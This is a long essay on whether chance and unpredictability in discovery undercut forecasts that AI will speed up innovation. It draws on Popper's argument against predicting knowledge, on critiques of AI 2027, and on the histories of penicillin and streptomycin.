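# Chance and unpredictability in innovation, and what they mean for forecasts of AI-driven progress

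## What the argument claims and which forecasts it challenges

An innovation is a new idea, finding or device that comes into use, and people have long disagreed about how far anyone can plan the discovery or invention behind it. Some see innovation as a rational process that managers can measure and prescribe, while others attribute it mainly to gifted individuals and to serendipity, which means finding something valuable without looking for it and recognising its value. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2016) describes this tension and names penicillin, heparin, X-rays and nitrous oxide as discoveries with serendipitous origins, although scientists later published step-by-step accounts of them.

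Many forecasters expect AI-driven progress, meaning scientific and technological advances that come from AI systems doing research or speeding it up. Some writers reply that innovation depends on luck, that intelligence does not affect luck, and that more capable AI therefore need not make innovation much faster. A person can accept one of these three claims without the others.

The chance claim is that people come upon innovations by accident or by trying things, and that no method leads to them.

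The importance claim is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will matter.

The rate claim is that nothing, greater intelligence included, makes innovations more likely.

The chance claim has considerable support. Splitting Infinity's *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing*, a blog essay aimed at optimists about AI, describes innovation as mostly "trying stuff" and keeping what works. Steam engines ran before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and chemists came across many drugs by accident. In *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, Taleb (2012), an essayist and former options trader, goes further and holds that outside physics there is vastly more evidence for results that came from luck than for results that came from directed research. He also supports the importance claim, arguing that one trial in a thousand can bring half of the total benefit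 and that nobody knows beforehand which trial it will be. *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous*, an essay reprinted by Nautilus, adds that the discoveries with the greatest impact are the most likely to be serendipitous, which would make them the hardest to plan for.

Few writers state the rate claim outright. The usual argument for it is about hindsight. When many people search in many directions, someone will happen to search in the right one, and afterwards that person looks cleverer than the rest. So a list of brilliant discoverers is poor evidence that brilliance produces discoveries, and a machine with more brilliance might do no better.

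### Scaling, and the step from capable AI to faster innovation

The forecasts that the argument challenges start from scaling, which means making AI more capable by using more computing power or data, building larger models, or running them for longer. Developers train a neural network, a program made of many connected units, by showing it very many examples and adjusting the strength of the connections when it makes mistakes. Bigger networks trained on more examples with more computation make fewer mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a tenfold increase in training computation tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and this relationship has held while model size grew a millionfold. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws, but they are observed patterns that may break down beyond the range of past experience.

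The inputs to AI development have grown quickly. According to the report, training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about two and a half times a year. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. More of the recent gains have come from further training after the initial phase and from letting models work on a problem for longer.

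In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much research-relevant thinking as all running AI systems do. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. To estimate growth in AI research effort, they multiplied two trends from early 2025. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, which together would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year. Once AI effort roughly equals human effort, the total would start to grow at something like the AI rate.

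The argument's last step is that more research effort produces more results. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as nearly obvious, writing that "few would deny that (all else equal) more researchers produce more research". In their model, total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of progress at past rates into that decade. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast similarly compressed progress in biology and medicine. Economists take a version of this step in the models of long-run growth cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which AI automates research, new ideas improve the AI, and growth becomes explosive.

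AI researchers were divided over a version of this reasoning in the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct.

The forecast's reasoning runs from scaling to capable AI, then to research effort, then to discoveries, and finally to the few discoveries that turn out to matter. None of the three claims is about scaling, so a person could accept them all and still expect machines far more intelligent than any human.

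The chance claim is about the hit rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. An attempt is one try at a discovery, such as an experiment, a candidate molecule or a proof idea. If no method leads to discoveries, a clever researcher's attempts succeed no more often than a dull one's. AI then could not speed up innovation by raising the hit rate, but it might still do so by making more attempts. The importance claim is about choosing among projects and findings. If it is true, AI cannot pick out the work that will change the world, and forecasters cannot say what the change will be. Discoveries of some kind could still come faster even if both claims are true. Only the rate claim conflicts with a forecast of faster discovery, because if it is true, effort does not produce discoveries at all. So the argument depends on whether the rate claim follows from the other two.

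### The argument among other doubts about AI

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate into two camps, each with a strong and a weak form. Transformationalists expect continued AI development to change society profoundly. Skeptics, a looser group, doubt that AI can or will do this. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics accept long-run technology forecasting but dispute the growth rates or the models. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that nobody can make meaningful predictions that far ahead, or that short-range predictions should take priority.

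Fisher and Severini trace the division to beliefs about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and what path technology will take. On the last point, they compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, obstacles that hold up progress until someone overcomes them. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, continues steadily if both grow at the same rate, and heads for a "singularity" of ever faster growth if innovations grow faster.

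The argument from chance is a skeptical one, but it fits neither form of skepticism well. Its premises, that nobody can foresee discoveries or their importance, are those of a strong skeptic. But strong skeptics say nobody can make long-range forecasts, and a confident conclusion that innovation will keep to its present pace is such a forecast. The more careful conclusion, that faster innovation need not follow, avoids this inconsistency but leaves fast progress a real possibility.

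Most other doubts about AI-driven progress do not depend on luck. Kelly argues in *Thinkism* that thinking alone cannot solve problems such as ageing, because cells metabolise slowly and experiments on them take calendar time. Splitting Infinity makes the same point with the image of a data centre full of Nobel laureates who spend most of their time waiting for results. This objection would hold even if every experiment had a foreseeable outcome. Kelly does accept that a very capable AI would speed up science. Another doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Fisher and Severini cite economists' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, judged it very unlikely that unexpected difficulty in research would be enough to prevent explosive growth.

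### Foreseeing a discovery and raising the rate of discovery

A small calculation shows why unpredictability does not by itself support the rate claim. Suppose that each attempt at some discovery succeeds with probability p = 1/10,000, and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

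1 − (1 − p)^N

For 1,000 attempts this is about 10%, and for 10,000 attempts it is about 63%. With 100,000 attempts, success is all but certain.

Each attempt in this example succeeds or fails by luck. Nobody can predict which one will succeed, and any particular attempt will probably fail. Even so, making ten times as many attempts raises the chance of a discovery more than sixfold. Whoever makes the successful attempt may well get undeserved credit for insight, as the hindsight point suggests, but making more attempts is still valuable. Better attempts would help too. If p rose to 1/1,000, then 1,000 attempts would have the same 63% chance. The chance claim rules out this improvement in p but does not affect N.

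If all 10,000 attempts repeat the same idea, they succeed or fail together, so the chance that any of them succeeds stays at 1/10,000. If they draw on only 100 different ideas, the chance is about 1%.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has given grounds for rejecting the calculation at its first step, choosing a value for p. Kauffman (2009), in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind*, points out that a probability requires a known set of possible outcomes. Nobody can list all the uses that evolution might find for an existing organ, or assign probabilities to them. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, extends this to technology, arguing that the uses of a screwdriver have no definite number or order and that no algorithm can find them all or, in general, find a new one. He calls such possibilities unprestatable, meaning that nobody can list them in advance.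 A system can be unpredictable even when its possibilities can be listed, because nobody can foresee how it will move among them. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, apply the distinction to AI and creativity. Kauffman's idea is related to Karl Popper's proof that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, but it concerns whether the possibilities can be listed at all.

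*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) examines this obstacle mathematically, asking whether one can state in advance the variables that a future description of a system will need. For a finite, fully specified deterministic system, this is possible in principle. There are finitely many ways to group the system's states, and its history eventually repeats, so an exhaustive search would find the variables, although the search might be impractical. For infinite systems, there may be no general method. Palessandro constructed one in which determining whether a variable will ever become relevant is equivalent to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

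This result supports Kauffman on foresight but gives little support to the rate claim. Anyone can run programs and note which ones finish, and running more programs for longer finds more that do. Likewise, in Palessandro's system one can compute which variables matter at any given time, but there is no general way to tell in advance. Kauffman's objection means that the figure of 1/10,000 is only an illustration, and that nobody should expect to measure p for discoveries of an unknown kind. But people keep finding new uses for screwdrivers without an algorithm, and the number they find presumably depends on how many people are trying.

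More attempts help if they differ from one another, if each takes few enough resources that many can be made, and if someone recognises the successes. The later cases test these conditions.

Even human researchers often duplicate one another's work, so separate attempts do not always differ. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that a hundredfold increase in research effort over a year does only as much as speeding research up about thirtyfold. AI may make the problem worse, since copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. *auto-psych* (2026), which describes AI agents that propose and test psychological theories, warns that scientists who consider only one set of agents' theories could miss good alternatives that those agents rate as improbable. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the possibility of many more incremental results while true changes of scientific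 framework become rarer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests instead that accidental discoveries like penicillin might become more common as AI spreads through the sciences, and perhaps the norm. These are conjectures, and which is nearer the truth probably depends on how people set up the search.

The time and resources needed to test an idea depend on the field. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, note that where research consists of testing many hypotheses, software can test them in parallel and at all hours. Their example is AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They count each setting of its network as a hypothesis, and its training tested a very large number of them. But a trial on patients takes as long for an idea from AI as for one from a person. If AI proposes a thousand times as many drugs but clinics can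 test no more than before, N does not change, and AI can help only by choosing better candidates.

Taleb's own conclusion goes against the rate claim. He argues that long-run gains come from an asymmetry rather than from luck alone. Failures cost little, and researchers can recognize and keep good results while discarding bad ones. Suppose a trial is equally likely to yield a gain of 10 or a loss of 10. Someone who must accept every result gains nothing on average, but someone who can discard the losses gains 5, less the cost of the trial. Taleb therefore recommends making each trial cheaper, running as many as possible and spreading the money evenly across them. He cites Gerhard Domagk, who searched for antimicrobial drugs by trying out dyes without much understanding of the biology.

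Someone has to recognise the good results in order to keep them. If researchers noticed only half of the successes in the example above, the chance that 10,000 attempts would lead to a recognised discovery would fall from 63% to 39%. The Nautilus essay makes a related point, that innovators with prepared minds are more likely to catch the unexpected. Recognising a success afterwards is easier than predicting it, and in mathematics or engineering a test may quickly show whether a result is good. But when the value of a finding stays hidden for decades, recognising it is almost as hard as predicting it.

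## Popper's proof that future knowledge cannot be predicted

The best-known argument that nobody can foresee discoveries is in the preface to the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for the view that social scientists should aim to predict history, and can do so by finding its underlying laws or trends. His main target was Marxism, whose followers believed that capitalism must end in socialism. But the argument applies to any forecast that depends on future knowledge, and forecasts of AI-driven progress depend on it almost entirely.

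### The argument and the proof behind it

By 1935 Popper had worked out most of the book's case, which he thought showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface he claimed to refute it. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, uses the refutation against people who base today's decisions on forecasts of the far future. It has five steps:

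1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can do for society what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. Therefore historicists are pursuing an aim that they cannot reach.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions must grant the first step. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which he found convincing in itself because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the preface, illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had known clearly what the internet would be and how it would work, the internet would have been part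 of the knowledge of 1957.

Popper accepted that this remark was not yet a proof. He published the proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he credited the technique to Alan Turing, and he outlined it in the earlier preface. He concluded that no "scientific predictor", whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. It would have to describe its own present state and then work out everything it will do up to the moment in question, including making the prediction, so the answer would come too late to be a prediction. Popper then extended the result to groups. People who exchange results amount to one large predictor, so a society cannot predict its own future knowledge either.

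A simpler construction, in the style of Turing's work on computers, shows why a faster machine would not help. Suppose someone builds a machine P to predict what any other machine will print at noon. A second engineer builds a machine D that contains a copy of P. D runs this copy to predict whether D itself will print 0 or 1, and then prints the other digit. P's prediction about D is therefore always wrong, although D works by fixed rules with no randomness. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) draws a general distinction between predictors outside and inside a universe in which every event follows from earlier ones. An outside observer could in principle predict everything in that universe, but a predictor inside it faces limits that do not come from ignorance.

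These are limits on complete and certain prediction. P may still be right about every machine that is not built to contradict it. In his review of *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". Much weaker kinds of self-prediction are common. For example, a computer can estimate when it will finish copying a file.

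Popper wrote that he had ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence it, and that social scientists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Some admirers have left out this qualification. Popper's publisher quotes the economic journalist Samuel Brittan, who wrote in 2005 that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

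Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper made the second step of his argument true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people do not yet know, then they cannot already know it, but this definition does not show that any such knowledge will arrive. The article's comparison is a professor who announces that his students will fail some exam questions because they cannot know answers they do not know. The objection is logically correct but does little to weaken Popper's argument, because he claimed only that future knowledge is unpredictable if human knowledge grows, and the objector also expects it to keep growing in ways that nobody anticipates.

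The same essay raises a harder point, that a person might know some things about the future without knowing all the important ones. Marxists could be right that capitalism is doomed even if nobody can foresee the rest of history. Popper could answer that new knowledge might upset any single forecast. A Marxist in 1900 could not have known that capitalism was doomed without knowing that no later discovery about running an economy would rescue it. This answer makes long-range forecasts less secure, including forecasts of slow progress, because each one assumes that nothing unknown will interfere.

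### The wheel, and prophecy

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre adopted Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) and gave it its best-known example. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre meant this to apply to radically new concepts, which people cannot describe until someone has thought of them.

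The example depends on how much detail the prediction contains. If the speaker had said only that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, he would have been right without inventing anything. Similarly, Mises Wire mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted the television without understanding how to make one.

Describing a thing also differs from knowing that it exists. In 1964 Peter Higgs and other physicists described a particle that experimenters did not find until 2012. They foresaw much of what the discovery would show, but they could not know whether the particle existed. Popper could reply that the new knowledge was the theory, which nobody had predicted. This seems fair, but it means that the proof does not apply to discoveries that fill in or confirm an existing idea, which make up much of science.

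In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch, a physicist who builds on Popper, uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, as an eclipse date follows from the theory of gravity, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. One of his examples of prophecy is the physicist Albert Michelson's statement in 1894 that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws. Quantum theory and relativity both began within the next eleven years.

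Deutsch thinks that adding probabilities does not turn a prophecy into a prediction. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a critical summary of a talk he gave in Oxford, reports his argument that people do not know the possible outcomes, the steps that might lead to them or the options they will have along the way, so they have nothing to assign probabilities to. This is close to Kauffman's objection to choosing a value for p, but Deutsch's argument rests on the fact that people have yet to create the relevant knowledge.

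### The argument against AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and far surpass human ability by the end of 2027. Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's philosophy, has criticised it in a long series of videos. A writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, has condensed the case against it into a short essay, which the writer says an AI model helped write.

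The essay follows Popper closely. Future knowledge depends on explanations that nobody has thought of yet, and these depend on creative guesses that nobody has made yet. Anyone who could predict those guesses would already have them. Forecasting the growth of knowledge is therefore impossible in principle, even with statistical models. Forecasters who concede that only their dates may be wrong don't avoid the problem, because they still treat the outcome as inevitable.

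The critique has more force against the scenario's month-by-month story than against its other forecasts. Each event in the story relies on earlier ones and on research results that nobody had when the scenario was written. But most of the forecast concerns what AI systems will be able to do, by what date, and how much they will speed up research. These predictions resemble the prediction of an easier way to move loads, which did not require anyone to invent the wheel. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did name two research advances, but researchers had already proposed both. One lets a model reason in a richer internal form than written text, and the other repeatedly trains a model on the results of its own slower, more careful work.

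The essay also argues that language models only recombine their training data and cannot originate explanations. If true, this would be a serious objection to the forecast, but it needs evidence separate from Popper's proof. The proof applies to human scientists as well as calculating machines, and human scientists make discoveries even though they cannot predict their own results.

Masrani objects that AI forecasts rest on trends rather than laws. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Trends can stop, and Popper thought that mistaking them for laws was the central error of historicism. Masrani therefore considers it nonsensical to say that people will have artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work) within 50 years.

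Masrani was answering Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that forecasts about AI and about climate differ only in degree. Daniel has a point, because future carbon dioxide emissions depend partly on technologies that nobody has invented. Climate scientists can use physical laws to calculate how much warming a given quantity of carbon dioxide will cause, but not how much people will emit, so they make separate projections for several possible emissions paths. AI forecasters can also make conditional forecasts, but they have no laws as firm as those of physics to connect the conditions with the results.

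### What people can foresee without knowing the content

Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, examined which kinds of prediction seem possible and where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal". For discoveries, the critique overshoots when people apply it to forecasts that don't specify what will be discovered, such as forecasts of whether someone will answer a question that people can already state. Mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, for instance, but had no proof until November 2026. Someone who predicted in 1900 that they would eventually settle it did not need to know any part of the proof, and so did not run into MacIntyre's paradox.

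A common reply to Deutsch, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed, makes the same point with chess. Anyone who could predict every move of a grandmaster would play at least as well as the grandmaster. A beginner cannot do this, yet a beginner can be almost certain that the grandmaster will beat another beginner. Chess ratings put numbers on such expectations using nothing but past results. In the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

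1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. The formula contains no information about moves.

Deutsch could accept all of this and say that the expected win is a prediction in his sense. Everyone knows the rules of chess and what counts as winning, and there is a good explanation of why grandmasters win, which is that they understand the game better. A search for unknown ideas, he could add, has no fixed rules. But he would then be accepting that a person can know something about an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, and the chess reply depends only on that point.

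The comparison is also weaker because a research question may have no answer of the kind people are looking for. The Higgs particle might not have existed, and the Riemann hypothesis may be false. Expecting better engineers to build a perpetual motion machine is like expecting a grandmaster to win from a lost position. A forecaster therefore needs some reason to think that success is possible, as well as confidence in the researchers.

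Deutsch's objection about unknown outcomes is also weaker here. By any given date, a conjecture will have been proved, disproved, or left open. Nobody can list the ideas that might lead to a proof, but a forecaster can assign probabilities to these three outcomes without such a list. Choosing those probabilities still takes evidence, such as how often mathematicians have settled comparable problems.

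The date of an invention is harder to predict than the invention itself. Leonardo da Vinci was sure that people would be able to fly, but the first powered flight came almost four centuries after his death. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, uses Leonardo to illustrate a distinction based on Popper's work. Scientists deduce a prediction from laws and known starting conditions, whereas a forecast extends a trend on the assumption that the conditions behind it will last. A lucky guess has neither basis. Jordan denied that Leonardo's confidence was a prediction or a forecast.

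By this standard, a dated statement about a future discovery is at best a forecast. Jordan thought forecasts could succeed over short periods, as estimates of population growth do, but fail over longer ones because conditions that nobody had considered begin to matter. That is a good reason to distrust exact dates and distant ones, but the unreliability is a matter of degree, and it doesn't come close to showing that nobody can predict roughly when a discovery will be made.

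People can also ask how often discoveries will come. Popper's theory of probability accepts that events may occur at a steady rate even though nobody can foresee them one by one. As Maynard Smith explained in the London Review of Books, Popper held that a penny has a propensity of one half to land heads, which is a property of the penny just as its mass is, even though nobody can predict a particular toss. Similarly, if chemists have tested 10,000 compounds of some type and found ten that kill a bacterium, they can expect about ten more from another 10,000 of the same type, without knowing which ones.

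Popper would probably have refused to extend this to science as a whole, because a propensity belongs to repeatable conditions and each major discovery changes the conditions for the next. Some of his defenders add that forecasters tacitly assume a labour theory of discovery, in which a certain amount of work yields a result of a certain depth, although nobody can measure how much remains to be understood before a given breakthrough. Both objections apply much more to precise, long-range forecasts of the number of discoveries than to short-range estimates for a type of search that people have already carried out many times.

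### When the predictor is more capable than the discoverer

Popper's proof concerns a predictor that tries to foresee its own results. Foreseeing someone else's results can be easy. A mathematics teacher often knows in advance which mistakes a pupil will make on a problem and which solution the pupil will then find, since the teacher already knows the solution.

The same might hold between a very capable AI and human researchers. Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, argues in *Human unpredictability is overrated* that people are surprisingly predictable. Researchers have used smartphone data to predict where people will be and what they will be doing, and the makers of Centaur, an AI model, say it can predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in ordinary language. Turchin agrees with Popper that nobody can predict societies accurately far ahead, but he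 attributes this to chaos, in which tiny differences in starting conditions grow until they change the outcome. Predicting a physicist's next theory is much harder than predicting choices in a psychology experiment, but a proof that predictors cannot predict their own future knowledge does not by itself rule it out.

Popper saw this gap and discussed prediction "from without" in *The Open Universe*. To foresee what a scientist will think of, an outside predictor would need to know almost everything that might affect the scientist's decisions, and so would have to be superhuman. This was a strong practical objection in Popper's day, but it is a weak one against forecasts that superhuman machines will be built.

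Telling people about a prediction can also change how they act. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, and machine D is an extreme case of it. A predictor could avoid the effect by keeping its forecast secret, but then the society that contains both the predictor and the scientists would not know what it will discover.

Popper's best defence combines his point about societies with MacIntyre's wheel example. If an AI predicts in full detail what a chemist will discover next year, the AI already has the discovery. Society's knowledge has grown with that prediction, and nobody predicted the growth. The unpredictable step has moved from the chemist to the AI, so Popper's conclusion about society stands. But the discovery has also come a year early, so in this defence of the proof AI speeds up discovery.

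### Unpredictable content and the pace of discovery

If the proof is valid, it was as valid in 1650 as in 1950, and science moved at very different speeds in those two periods. Progress can therefore be slow or fast even if nobody can predict what people will discover, and the proof does not settle what would change the speed. The claim that more or better research brings more discoveries, if other things stay equal, has the conditional form that Popper expressly allowed, and evidence can count for or against it.

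Popper thought that people could change the pace of progress. Later in *The Poverty of Historicism* he asked how someone might halt scientific progress, and suggested closing laboratories, suppressing journals and conferences, and finally suppressing books and speech. He concluded that progress depends heavily on institutions, though none can guarantee it. Deutsch holds a similar view. In the Oxford talk he argued that the "good guys" will make faster progress than the "bad guys", and one of his defenders in the discussion below *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* wrote that peaceful, cooperative societies are better suited to making progress. Both philosophers therefore rejected the rate claim, while denying that anyone can foresee the content of new knowledge.

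## Penicillin: how much of discovery is accident

Popper showed at most that people cannot foresee what they will discover. Many people also believe that discoveries come about by luck, and they most often cite penicillin, the first widely used antibiotic. Penicillin did begin with a run of luck, but turning it into a drug took another twelve years and much planning, and the next major antibiotic came from a systematic search.

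### From a contaminated dish to a routine search

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, came back from holiday to a pile of dishes in which he had been growing staphylococci, bacteria that cause boils and wound infections. Mould had contaminated one dish, and the bacterial colonies around it were dissolving. This depended on several accidents. The mould belonged to a strain that makes more penicillin than most, and its spores had probably drifted up from a laboratory on the floor below, where a colleague studied moulds. Fleming had also left the dish on his bench instead of in a warm incubator. This mattered because penicillin kills bacteria only while they are growing, so the mould had to establish itself before they multiplied. Ronald Hare, a former colleague, later tried to reproduce the effect and succeeded only when he let the mould grow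 first at a cool temperature. He found from weather records that London had a cool spell at the start of Fleming's holiday and warmer days after it.

Fleming's next steps owed much less to luck. In the early 1920s he had discovered lysozyme, an enzyme in tears and mucus that dissolves some bacteria, so he had some idea what dissolving colonies might mean. He grew the mould in broth, filtered the broth, and found that it killed several dangerous kinds of bacteria without harming rabbits or white blood cells. But he and his assistants could not purify the active substance, which broke down easily. In his 1929 paper, he recommended it mainly for clearing unwanted bacteria out of laboratory cultures. Others, including the physicist John Tyndall in the 1870s, had already seen moulds suppress bacteria but had not taken the observation much further.

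Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper in 1938 while surveying research on substances that microbes use against one another. He and Howard Florey, the head of the pathology school there, set out to purify penicillin. Their colleague Norman Heatley worked out how to extract it from acidified broth into a solvent and then into slightly alkaline water, leaving many of the impurities behind. On 25 May 1940 Florey injected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and gave four of them penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive.

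Luck still played a part in the work. Penicillin is poisonous to guinea pigs, and Florey might have dropped it if he had tested it on them instead of on mice. American researchers later collected moulds from around the world to find one that made more penicillin, and the best came from a melon in a market near their laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. It was a coincidence that the melon was so close, but less of a coincidence that they found a better mould somewhere, because they were testing so many.

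Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers University, made this kind of search routine. From 1939 his students grew each soil microbe on a dish beside other bacteria and looked for a clear zone where the bacteria failed to grow. Many times a week, they deliberately produced the effect Fleming had seen by accident. In 1943 one of the students, Albert Schatz, isolated streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis. According to the round figures usually given, the group examined 10,000 cultures, of which about 1,000 acted against bacteria and 100 still looked promising after further tests. The group isolated ten active substances, including streptomycin. Drug companies copied the method and found many more antibiotics over the next two decades, although later searches for drugs have been less productive.

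### Blind variation and selective retention

A defender of the chance claim could answer that Waksman's systematic search still depended on luck. He found the right culture by trying thousands of wrong ones, with no theory to lead him to it. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all discovery works this way, even when it happens in someone's head. *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014) quotes his view that "all processes leading to expansions of knowledge" involve blind variation and selective retention.

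The mechanism needs a source of variations, a test that rejects most of them, and a way to keep the survivors as the starting point for the next round. In evolution these are mutation, natural selection and inheritance. In thinking, according to Campbell, a person tries ideas against a mental picture of the world, forgets most of the failures, and keeps what fits. Variation is blind if the right idea is no more likely to come up when someone needs it than at any other time. It does not have to be random, since a radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is also blind if the order does not depend on where the aircraft are. Corneli and his co-authors note that the psychologist Dean Simonton, who developed the theory further, put BACON in this class. BACON was a computer program that used rules of thumb to search data for scientific laws.

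Campbell had a strong argument for applying this to everything. A scientist who goes straight to the right answer must already have known something about where it lay, and somebody had to acquire that knowledge. If they acquired it without trial and error, they too must have known something beforehand. Eventually the chain reaches people who were going beyond what anyone knew, and Campbell saw no way of doing that except blindly. He added that people should not expect a marvellous discovery to have an equally marvellous cause, just as nobody credits a successful mutation with foresight. In *Serendipity*, Morley and de Rond (2010) similarly conclude that scholars may have vastly overstated the idea that discovery has a distinct logic.

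But the theory still allows skill to matter a great deal. A combination lock with four ten-digit wheels has 10,000 combinations, and trying them in order takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, 40 attempts are always enough. The person still guesses every digit blindly, but can keep each correct one instead of having to get all four right at once. Scientific knowledge often works like the clicks. For example, a chemist who understands why a compound failed can keep the part that worked.

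Campbell thought creative people differ from others in how many ideas they try, how varied those ideas are, how accurate their mental picture of the world is, and how well they select among their ideas. A machine could be better than people at any of these. His theory therefore supports the view that discovery always includes trial and error, but it also implies that intelligence affects how often discoveries come.

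### Unexpected results in working laboratories

Campbell argued mostly from principle and from discoverers' recollections. Kevin Dunbar, another psychologist, watched scientists at work. In the early 1990s he spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories, recording weekly meetings, interviewing the scientists, and reading their grant proposals and draft papers. According to Times Higher Education, more than half of the experiments discussed in his recordings gave unexpected results, meaning results that differed from what the scientists had predicted. An article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* puts the share above 75% in some laboratories.

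*Better Science Through Failure*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that the scientists almost always blamed these results on a mistake, even when the same anomaly had appeared several times. Dunbar and his colleague Jonathan Fugelsang found that scientists first looked for a fault in their method. If the result kept coming back, they brought in colleagues, tried analogies from other fields and began to consider new theories. Control experiments, in which researchers leave out the factor they are testing, helped them tell a real effect from an error. So laboratories have methods for dealing with surprises, although nobody can plan when they will occur. Dunbar told Times Higher Education that there was some truth in the idea of accidental discovery, but "a large myth surrounding it too".

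People often quote Dunbar and his colleagues as estimating that 30 to 50% of scientific discoveries are accidental in some sense. The words "in some sense" matter, because a deliberate experiment can also give an unexpected result, such as when it shows that a hypothesis is false. Most surprises in a laboratory are bad samples or small puzzles that never lead to an important discovery.

### Krauss's study of major discoveries

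For *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Alexander Krauss, who studies how science works, examined over 750 famous discoveries. According to *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a summary of the study, the sample includes all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022, and others from leading textbooks and "top 100" lists of great scientists. About one in six of the discoveries in the sample had a reported serendipitous moment.

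This figure is compatible with Dunbar's because the two men counted different things. Dunbar counted experiments whose results differed from a prediction, and he recorded them as they happened. Krauss counted major discoveries whose history includes a report of a lucky find. Suppose a field runs 1,000 experiments, of which 500 give unexpected results and six lead to major discoveries, one of them serendipitous. Dunbar's method would give 50%, and Krauss's would give about 17%.

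Estimates of how often chance plays a part in discovery vary widely. Campanario (1996), in *Using 'Citation Classics' to study the incidence of serendipity in scientific discovery*, analysed 205 commentaries by scientists on their own highly cited papers. Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, give his figure as 8.3%, alongside 17% from a survey of over 3,000 researchers and 33% from another report. They point out that people tell stories of lucky accidents only when the accidents end well. Scientists may also leave luck out of their papers, because they usually present their work as a logical sequence. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than these estimates.

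Krauss's main finding is that the first use of a powerful new tool usually set off the lucky moments. An improved microscope revealed cells, a discharge tube (a glass tube that carries an electric current through thin gas) revealed X-rays, and a better spectrograph revealed the first planet outside the solar system known to orbit a star like the Sun. Other researchers with the same tools could have found the same things. A companion paper, *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026), counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if researchers had developed the tool recently and were applying it to the problem for the first time. If he is right, people can make serendipity more frequent by building instruments, and the rate claim is false.

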